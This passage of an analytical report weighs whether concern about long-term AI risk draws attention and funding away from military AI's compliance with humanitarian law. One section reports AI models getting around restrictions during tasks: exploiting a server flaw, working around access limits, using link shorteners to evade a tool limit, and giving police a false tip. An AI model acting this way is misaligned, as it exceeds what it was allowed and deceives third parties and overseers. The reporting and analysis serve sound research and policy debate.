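2. Long-term AI risk takes a share of them that would otherwise go to making military AI comply with IHL.
3. Compliance is worse as a result.
4. Nothing gained elsewhere makes up for the loss.

Therefore, some of the effort that now goes to long-term risk should go to compliance.

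Premise 1 is trivially true if it means only that a minister's time is limited. The argument also requires that both causes draw on the same pool of time, money or attention, and that the pool not grow when one of them attracts interest. A small country's disarmament mission fits this description well, since a diplomat who spends a week at a summit on frontier AI loses a week of preparation for the weapons talks. Philanthropy fits less well, because someone who gives money out of fear of extinction may never have considered giving it to humanitarian lawyers. Public attention can even grow, if people who become interested in AI through stories about rogue machines go on to read about its use in drawing up target lists.

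Premise 2 depends on where money and staff would otherwise have gone. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on long-term AI risk. Had it never heard of the subject, it might have spent the money on the laws of war, algorithmic bias or malaria, or kept it. If one dollar in twenty would have gone to humanitarian law, compliance has lost $500,000 rather than the full $10 million. Similarly, an engineer who leaves a frontier-safety team could join a weapons evaluation unit, but could also take a better-paid job in advertising. Showing that one budget rose while the other fell would not be enough to establish the premise, because a change of government could cause both.

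Premise 3 is true only if compliance suffered because the missing resources were unavailable. An army that wants to test its software properly but can't find evaluators would do better with more of them. But some of the recent failures had other causes. The Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-harm staff were a choice about priorities within the military, and more diplomats probably wouldn't have overcome American and Russian opposition at the CCW. Attention might have made more difference than money in both cases, because governments find it easier to cut an office or block a treaty when few voters are watching. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for public attention, which is also the resource most likely to grow.

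Premise 4 can be read narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading is that work on long-term risk does nothing to improve compliance. This is doubtful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military AI will have the same weaknesses as any other AI system. If so, finding and fixing those weaknesses helps both causes. The broad reading is that the reduction in catastrophic risk is worth less than the compliance lost. Defending this claim requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophes are, which critics usually avoid giving by calling the catastrophes speculative.

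Some people would reject the comparison because compliance with IHL is a legal duty, and a state can't excuse a violation by funding research on superintelligence. This is a good answer to a state, but private donors and researchers have no duty to work on weapon reviews. If the argument is about what they should do, premise 4 needs a defence.

### Resources, rules and company interests

The four premises are all about resources. Critics often add two other claims: that long-term concern leads to rules that miss military systems, and that it serves the interests of AI companies. Each of these claims, including the one about resources, can be true while the others are false. A parliament could pass a law on extinction risk without taking resources from humanitarian law, yet define dangerous AI in a way that leaves out every targeting system in use. And a company might profit from talk of extinction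 even if the danger were real.

The claim that long-term fears serve company interests was already common in 2023. *Nature*'s editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation. In replies collected by the Science Media Centre, Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute called the big technology companies' warnings a "distraction technique" that turns attention from the people who develop AI to its imagined future powers. The philosopher Carissa Véliz suspected that the chief executives of some companies would rather avoid other issues, such as the erosion of democracy. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT, also warned of "anti-competitive special pleading" in the industry's calls for regulation, but he thought it prudent to treat superintelligent AI as a threat to our existence. These two views are consistent because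 a warning can be true even if a company gives it out of self-interest.

The more specific claim about the laws of war is that a company that sells to armed forces has a reason to prefer questions about pathogens to questions about who died after its software proposed a target. That preference harms compliance only if legislators and journalists go along with it. The AI Now Institute goes further and charges that companies have redefined safety, which mainly concerns how they write their commitments and contracts.

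### What "Mind the Gap" argues

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) makes the most detailed case that long-term concern has shaped the rules. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, and Meredith Whittaker is president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. They say that debate about the national security dangers of general-purpose models, which they call foundation models, has concentrated on whether someone might use them to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a danger they consider hypothetical. Meanwhile, armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, where mistakes kill civilians. The AI Now Institute's short summary of the paper, also titled *Mind the Gap*, says that CBRN concerns "are not most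 pressing".

According to Khlaaf and colleagues, this focus led policymakers to two tools that do nothing about surveillance and targeting. One is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which special duties apply. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In 2024 almost no model passed the general threshold, so the order in effect exempted the models that armed forces were using.

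Software for a single military task can be much smaller. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each item of training data. A model with 100 million parameters could rank a million people as possible targets, but training it on 10 billion items would take only 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one 17-millionth of the threshold.

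The other tool is to restrict the release of model weights, the values learned in training that let anyone who has them run the model. Khlaaf and colleagues answer that an adversary often does not need the weights. Someone who can only send questions to a model can still extract some of its training data or train a copy on its answers.

Khlaaf and colleagues instead see the danger in the data. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems relied on personal information, and Khlaaf says in Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* that belonging to the same WhatsApp group as a Hamas member can count against a person. Commercial models also learn from personal data, which their makers collect from the web or buy from brokers, and no known method reliably stops a model from revealing it. A commercial model can therefore link data that people gave to advertisers to an army's list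 of targets. Hostile states can exploit such a model in the same way, and they can also plant false or malicious material on the web so that a model later trained on it misbehaves. Khlaaf and colleagues want developers to keep personal data out of training sets and trace every component of a military system to its source. They add that it may be necessary to cut military AI off from commercial models altogether.

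The paper had little evidence about foundation models in war when it was written. It treats Lavender as a precedent and says that it is not a foundation model, though Defense One describes it as one. The paper's other evidence was mostly sales pitches, such as one for using OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to help Pentagon computers recognize things on a battlefield, and one for a product from the company Primer that writes targeting reports from public sources. The US military's later use of Claude in the war against Iran is a better example.

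The argument is less convincing about why the rules missed military systems. Regulators designed the compute threshold to catch models that could help with pathogens, so its failure to catch Lavender is not a defect. Some other rule should cover Lavender, and the European Union's AI Act suggests that fear of CBRN weapons is not what kept governments from writing one. The act also has a compute threshold, of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But it separately excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, because EU countries keep responsibility for their own national security. That exclusion would apply whatever the threshold was, and even if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence.

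The American policies that the paper criticized did not last. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to report large training runs. In May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a January rule restricting exports of the most advanced models' weights. If these policies had been taking the place of rules on targeting, their removal should have made room for such rules. Instead the military brought commercial models closer to its targeting work. This is only one case, and an administration that disliked regulation would probably not have filled the space anyway. Still, it fits better with a government that did not want to bind its armed forces than with one distracted by concerns about pathogens.

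Khlaaf and colleagues also rely on a catastrophic risk. They cite simulations in which off-the-shelf models made decisions that escalated conflicts, and warn of the consequences in a confrontation between nuclear-armed states. So they object mainly that the risk of a terrorist using a chatbot to cause a catastrophe draws attention away from the risk that military use of AI will cause one.

### The formal reconstruction and its civilian examples

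Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument with two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second says that if it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. For each effect the authors ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Their main objections are these:

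| Alleged effect | Objections by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, and investment could also pay for work on current harms. |
| Executives dominate policy | They already had power and money. Academics, politicians and civil society also signed the 2023 statement, and industries such as tobacco have usually played risks down. |
| Companies steer debate to future risks | Google took an image generator offline over biased pictures. Frightening the public is also a risky way to avoid regulation. |
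| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Biden's order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. |

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. Worry about very large risks can lead people to think about many kinds of harm, and they cite an analysis in which the blogger Erich Grunewald found no fall in attention to current harms. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might spend money on removing biased and abusive text from training data, which would be useless under some theories of existential risk. Overall, they judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported", which leaves open that better evidence could support it.

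Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The paper defends a concern on which the institute raises money, but it sets out its reasoning step by step, so readers can check it. Two other authors, Andrew Rebera and Ann-Katrien Oimann, work at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, so it is a little surprising that the paper tests the argument only on civilian cases.

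These examples don't apply well to weapons. Swoboda and colleagues explain the continued interest in current harms partly by politicians' wish to win elections and companies' wish to protect their brands. Both motives work when the victims are voters or customers. A Californian shown in a deepfake can vote against the governor, but a family in Minab can't vote in US elections. A company loses business if it offends the users of its image generator, but it may win a larger contract if its software helps an army strike faster. Secrecy adds to the problem, because the public can't easily take an interest in strikes it never hears about. So attention to targeting could fall even if attention to deepfakes held up well.

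There are also reasons to expect less diversion in the military case. Defence ministries pay their own lawyers and testers from budgets separate from those of AI-safety charities, and the ICRC was working on the laws of war long before the current concerns about AI. The civilian evidence therefore can't show whether long-term fears have diverted resources from humanitarian law.

The executive order illustrates this. Swoboda and colleagues cite it as evidence that politicians attend to present harms, while Khlaaf and colleagues cite it as an example of rules that miss military AI. Both are right, because the order addressed bias and fraud alongside catastrophic risk, but its reporting threshold did not cover the models in military use. Even if fears of extinction do not crowd out work on biased hiring software, neither may improve compliance with the laws of war.

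### Price's case for handling both risks together

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks critics such as *Nature*'s editors overlook a basic rule of safety. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) says roughly that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency departments follow this rule when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, so as not to miss a heart attack. The rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to set a catastrophic risk aside.

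Price's main illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. Price suggests the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for a technology that might kill everybody.

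A chance of 1 in 10 million that eight billion people die amounts to 800 expected deaths, about five times the toll that the UN mission counted in Minab. So even a catastrophe this unlikely would deserve some attention. But the calculation is incomplete. Price's figure is per flight, and it is unclear whether the equivalent of a flight for AI should be a year, a new model, or the whole development of the technology. The calculation also doesn't show how many of those expected deaths another million dollars would prevent, which a donor choosing between the two causes needs to know.

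One objection is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a dreadful enough outcome. Price accepts that this would be a problem for truly tiny probabilities, but replies that those claimed for AI are far from tiny. The general principle should be familiar to humanitarian lawyers, since their rule on doubtful civilian status also puts the burden of proof on the side whose mistake would do the most harm.

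Price argues that governments will have to regulate both short-term and long-term risks, and that the choices they make now may constrain later ones. He grants that time and money are finite, but thinks this is a reason for dealing with the risks together, because doing so makes inefficient specialization less likely. His argument is persuasive where one piece of work serves both purposes, but less helpful to a ministry that is short of evaluators and has to choose what they test first. Some specialization is also efficient, since a lawyer who advises on air strikes needs years of training unrelated to superintelligence.

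His reply works best against Sharkey and *Nature*, who dismissed the long-term risk outright. It hardly affects the argument of Khlaaf and colleagues, who could agree that CBRN misuse deserves attention and still object to rules that overlook targeting.

### Whether long-term risk is still speculative

Critics who call a risk speculative may mean that nothing like it has ever happened, that it depends on technology nobody has, or that the reasoning behind it is weak. In 2023 they could make all three claims about loss of control over AI. The events of 2026 have weakened some of those claims.

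In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models included Mythos 5, one of the company's most powerful, and could reach those systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

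The cases the company published in October are more telling, because a model got around a limit in several of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

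The real-world impact was minimal, and Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September. The link shortener case should not be read as an attempted takeover. In an earlier risk assessment of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks, but did not believe that the model had dangerous goals of its own. Both judgements come from the company that makes the models. Still, observed cases as well as thought experiments now support the claim that capable systems will sometimes get around restrictions to finish a task. This matters to humanitarian law because a list of protected sites is also a restriction that can keep a system from completing its task.

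The technology also looks closer than it did. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told The Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. His forecast shortened during the year. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and two months later he gave a range of three to five, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻.

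Hassabis runs a company that is trying to build AGI, so his forecast is also good publicity. In the same interview he said that legislating before people understand the technology would almost certainly produce bad regulation, which he called worse than none. Critics who think talk of the long term serves companies will notice that the two views fit together well. He could still be right about the date, and two to three years is less time than states have spent discussing autonomous weapons at the CCW. But AGI would not necessarily be dangerous, and a forecast of when it will arrive is not evidence either way.

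The reasoning behind long-term fears is still the part most open to objection. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the claim that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He accepts that power is useful but denies that this shows a system will seek it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments don't show this.

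One of these arguments is a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, they show that most ways an agent could value the possible outcomes favour keeping options open, and being switched off removes nearly all of them. Thorstad answers with an invented example, Dreamland, a large set of connected, harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it might count sheep for ever. Turner's method of counting implies that most agents would choose to go there. If that is right, designers can easily make a dangerous system harmless. If it is wrong, because a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, then counting possible values is a poor guide to what agents do.

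Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which he takes as a sign that language models are less likely to pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm. The 2026 incidents make this evidence look weaker, because a model may act differently during a task than it says it would in conversation. But a false tip to the police is far from disempowering humanity, and on that main point Thorstad's objection stands.

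Thorstad and Price seem to disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks the present level of international concern requires a correspondingly strong argument, whereas Price wants a very strong argument from anybody who dismisses the risk. The two demands are compatible if they apply to different decisions, since a weak argument can justify studying a possible catastrophe without justifying moving a large budget. In that case, defenders of premise 4 can't dismiss all long-term work as speculative, but they can still ask what each additional million would achieve. Thorstad's doubts would not necessarily benefit humanitarian law. The causes he names as more attractive if the long-term risk is small include poverty, global health and climate change, so a donor who took his advice might spend nothing on weapon reviews.

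## Evidence on whether attention and money are diverted

Researchers have studied only a small part of the question of where readers, donors and officials would otherwise have put their attention and money. They know more about readers than about donors or officials.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's present problems, such as bias, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote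 real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The existential headlines did affect them: on a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. If the distraction argument is true of readers, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of present harms. These are the changes in those ratings:

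| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

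The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, a few of which would look significant by luck.

Six of the seven changes are rises, though only the first is clear. The other is a drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger June experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true change in June between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A small loss of concern is still possible, but one as large as in May is unlikely, at least among Americans.

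The implications for the laws of war are much less clear, because none of the present harms the article names (bias, misinformation, deepfakes and job losses) is military. People's concern for strangers under an air strike could be easier to displace than worry about their own jobs.

The ratings also didn't force participants to choose between dangers, since they could give every one a ten. A survey of the public can't show how ministries divide their staff or how foundations choose their grants. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions'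 agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, once accepted the distraction argument but has publicly said he was wrong. He distinguishes individuals' opinions from the work of the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and thinks the argument was mistaken about both because people concerned about AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts. This is an informed observer's impression, and his example, President Biden's executive order, did little about military AI.

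Specialists also seem to worry about weapons. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. "Weapons & cyberattacks" came first with 26.8%, ahead of "dangerous capabilities" with 21.6%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%. But experts who chose the first category may have had terrorists or hackers in mind, so its lead doesn't measure concern for IHL. *From Paperclips to Bombs* studies posts on LessWrong, an online forum where long-term risk has been a founding concern. After the release of ChatGPT, discussion there moved towards tangible risks, and most authors wrote about both kinds of risk. The two camps are evidently less separate than the argument assumes, at least in what they post about, though posting takes little time away from other work.

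### Searches, summits and grants in 2023

In a 2023 analysis that Swoboda and colleagues cite, Erich Grunewald looked for signs of distraction in evidence other than surveys. Concern about extinction had risen sharply that spring, after the open letter calling for a pause and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Grunewald compared Google searches, the online following of well-known critics, new policies and charitable grants before and after this rise.

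Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies), while searches for AI ethics rose by a full standard deviation and searches for algorithmic bias by half of one. The distraction argument predicts a fall in searches for autonomous weapons, but Grunewald's statistical analysis did not tie this one to interest in existential risk. An increase of one standard deviation in that interest changed searches for autonomous weapons by an estimated +0.1, with a plausible range from −0.16 to +0.30. The estimate assumes that no unmeasured event moved both series, which Grunewald admits is unrealistic. News from Ukraine, for example, could raise or lower searches for weapons regardless of what anyone wrote about extinction.

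The grants he found went to critics of civilian AI. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ten American philanthropies then announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Long-term fears had clearly not stopped this funding, but these grants don't show what happened to funding for groups that work on weapons.

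Grunewald found some evidence of crowding out in the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, where three of the four sessions on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. He thought this was weak, since governments have good reason to use a world summit to discuss dangers that cross borders.

His data end only months after the change he was studying, and foundations often take longer than that to shift their funding. He also works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people who fear catastrophe than to their critics. The larger problem today is that funding has changed drastically since he wrote.

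### The size and origin of the money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest private funder of AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The organization expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

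Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Coefficient. Its estimates add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The totals are rough because some of the 2026 figures are targets and some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. They also exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

| Use of the money | Amount |
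|---|---|
| AI safety grants by the 13 funders, expected for 2026 | about $1.85 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, 2025 | $351 million |
| All US military work on civilian harm, per year before the cuts of 2025 | about $80 million |
| Future of Life Institute's grants, 2025 | $7.1 million |
| Pentagon budget request for autonomous systems, fiscal year 2026 | $13.4 billion |

The programme's annual cost of $80 million is an estimate by officials in Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Coefficient's August commitments would have paid for the whole programme for more than four years, so the complaint about priorities is understandable. But the Pentagon's request for autonomous systems in a single year was about 170 times the programme's cost. If compliance is short of money, the weapons budget is the first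 place to look.

The bulletin covers only AI safety, so it can't show whether campaigns and research on autonomous weapons gained or lost income in the same years. It lists loss of control, pathogens, cybersecurity, concentration of power and international agreements among the topics funders want to support, but doesn't mention autonomous weapons or the laws of war. A humanitarian lawyer would probably find it hard to get a grant from most of these funders. That doesn't show that money was diverted, though, because they may never have funded such work.

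Much of the money comes from a few people, which makes its likely alternative uses easier to guess. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also gave about $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave the rest. Coefficient's other large causes include global health and farm animal welfare. When it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it normally donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. If Tuna and Moskovitz had not been concerned about superintelligence, they would more plausibly have spent the money on mosquito nets than on weapon reviews.

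Funders of work on long-term AI risk might otherwise have kept their money, at least for now. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its total giving grew by more than 50% in 2025, and in 2026 it was also giving much more to global health and animal welfare. So far, its funding for long-term AI risk has not grown at the expense of its other causes, as it would have to if its total budget were fixed.

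A few funders are active in both fields. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against autonomous weapons as well as on existential risk, and in 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about small drones that hunt people. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has one fund for frontier AI and another for nuclear weapons policy. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme with the National Science Foundation that offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for research on making AI interpretable, robust and controllable.

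Trade-offs should be easiest to see in an organization that has to choose what to fund, such as the Future of Life Institute. According to Manifund, the largest of its eight grants in 2025 were $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95 million to IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI. The institute's only open funding programme pays people who make videos and other content about AI safety. In September 2026 it announced that it would give priority to the industry's "race-to-replace", the growing harms of advanced systems, and loss of control. A film about targeting software would presumably have lower priority. This is the closest the funding evidence comes to showing diversion, but it concerns one small programme, and the film-maker might well find funding elsewhere.

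AI safety organizations also compete for people. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries, and it gave $10 million to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute meant to draw top mathematicians into the field. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, offers up to $200,000 to someone who switches to AI safety or biosecurity full-time. These programmes are designed to move people out of other work, but whether those people would otherwise have tested weapons depends partly on who was hiring testers.

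### The Pentagon's own choices

Armed forces pay for most of their compliance work themselves, so when that work shrinks, the simplest explanation is that a defence ministry decided to cut it. The United States is a well-documented example. Its Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

In August 2022 the US Department of Defense adopted a plan to prevent and investigate civilian harm, with 133 actions to complete by the end of fiscal year 2025. The plan did not deal specifically with AI, but it funded much of what a military needs for its targeting software to comply with IHL, including analysts of civilian life in war zones, investigators, and "red teams" who challenge proposed strikes. The Pentagon's inspector general reported that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed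 the other four (DoD OIG, 2026).

The programme had struggled to find staff even before anyone tried to close it. Officials from 14 parts of the department told the inspector general that they had difficulty hiring and training qualified people. The inspector general blamed slow civil-service hiring and the lack of recognized qualifications for the work, not competition from AI safety. The skills in short supply were targeting, red teaming and analysis of the civilian environment, which few of the mathematicians who might work on AI safety have.

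The department had asked Congress for extra resources and received them, so money was not the obstacle either. Then the political leadership changed. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's hub, was a target even before President Trump took office, and that on his first day officials were under orders to plan its "disestablishment". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders for their views. Defense One, citing memos and unnamed officials, reported that Hegseth considered the programme "woke" and out of step with "maximum lethality", and expected the commanders to agree.

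Hegseth offered commanders three options for the programme: cut 65% of its staff, keep a small office in Washington, or abolish it. Nine commanders chose the first, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. The Army, under a civilian appointee, favoured abolition and called the programme redundant.

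Hegseth never announced a formal decision on the programme, but the Army stopped paying for a shared database of civilian-harm incidents and for red-team instructors. *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) describes how the Army merged the centre into other offices, a change that one official called streamlining and another called "strategic sidelining". Defense One reports that by the start of the war on Iran, the programme had shrunk from almost 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had only one of its 16 specialists left, although it had said it needed at least nine.

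The inspector general found that the department may as a result be breaking its own policy on civilian casualties, which federal law requires it to have and follow. The department's policy chief did not agree that the department needed a plan to comply. The Intercept (2026) reports that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025 while the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. If AI displaced any of this work, the reason was officials' confidence in current software, not fear of future systems.

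The Pentagon made a similar cut to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee the testing of major weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that the law did not require, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that he limited it to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he argued in his memo that the cuts would save $300 million a year and that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons. Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a news report that the testing office's budget was cut by 80%.

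Congress's auditor, GAO, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the testing office had 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June, and 45 by January 2026. The office also cut its oversight list from 265 weapon programmes to 173, for several reasons. Even so, each civilian post now covers almost four programmes, up from three. Staff told GAO that they had to oversee weapons outside their expertise, and that the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults had grown. The staff losses are badly timed, because AI software needs new tests after every update.

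None of these accounts gives long-term AI risk as a reason for the cuts. Officials don't always state their real motives, but fear of uncontrollable AI would be an unlikely reason to dismiss the people who test weapons. The engineers and analysts left because the department abolished their posts or made clear that it might, so they would have left without being recruited elsewhere.

Public interest in civilian harm appears to depend much more on whether people hear about the deaths than on what else they read about AI. Attention came back in 2026, after American strikes had killed hundreds of civilians in Yemen and Iran. Eleven senators wrote to Hegseth about the school in Minab, and in April the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restoring 70 full-time posts. That same year, grants for AI safety roughly tripled and long-term risk was constantly in the news. A defender of the distraction argument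 could still say that the cuts in early 2025 were possible only because the public was looking elsewhere, and this can't be ruled out.

The recovery is partial at best. In September 2026 a multinational group on protecting civilians in war met at NATO's headquarters. The United States had co-founded the group but sent no delegation (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). The American case also doesn't show what happens in the foreign ministries of small countries, where diversion is most likely and evidence is scarcest.

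### What a proper test would need

No published study appears to have identified a funder, ministry or researcher who would have worked on IHL compliance if long-term AI risk had not drawn their attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, from September 2026, still treats the effects on funding and expertise as an open question. Studies could look for these effects, using different methods for money, officials and researchers.

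Researchers could best measure whether AI safety grants draw people away from work on military AI's compliance with the law by comparing applicants who narrowly won a career-change grant with those who narrowly missed one. Suppose BlueDot scored its applicants, and researchers followed 100 from each group. The two groups would be almost equally able and equally keen on AI safety. If four of those who missed out went on to test weapons or advise armies on the law, and only one of the winners did, the grants would have drawn three people per hundred away from that work. If the rejected applicants mostly went to software companies, the grants would have drawn away almost nobody.

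Diversion is harder to measure in ministries, because no one assigns summits to countries by score. One could compare countries that took on a large role in AI safety diplomacy with similar countries that did not, and count the officials who work on weapons law before and after. If the average fell from four officials to three in the first group and from four to three and a half in the second, half of the first group's loss would have happened anyway. Looking only at the first group would wrongly attribute the loss of a whole post to AI safety.

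To find out whether a funder diverts money from one concern to the other, a researcher needs a list of the proposals that narrowly missed funding and the minutes or scores that show why. The ideal source would be a fund that ranks work on autonomous weapons and on loss of control together, since each grant visibly displaces the next proposal down. The second best would be the Future of Life Institute's budget, broken down by cause for every year since 2015. Interviews with donors would also help, though people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done with money they have given away.

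Even if any of these studies found diversion, it would not show whether compliance got worse. A researcher would also have to show that the loss of a particular person or grant affected a specific task, such as a weapon review that nobody finished or a target list that nobody checked against recent images. At the Pentagon in 2025, a researcher could not have traced the effect that far, because the civilian-harm posts that a qualified applicant might have filled no longer existed.

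## Why military AI and advanced AI are negotiated in separate forums

Governments discuss autonomous weapons and the risks of advanced AI in separate meetings, whose written mandates mostly keep the subjects apart. If fear of advanced AI caused this separation, that would be stronger evidence for the distraction argument than anything in the funding figures.

### Civilian forums that leave defence out

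In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, its 40 members write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but only "in the non-military domain". One of its two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio, is among the best-known scientists who warn about loss of control of AI. The panel may study human oversight of AI systems. Automation bias can lead doctors to accept a program's wrong diagnoses and officers to accept wrong targets, but the panel's mandate covers only the medical case.

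The General Assembly had set the same limit in March 2024, in a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that the United States proposed.

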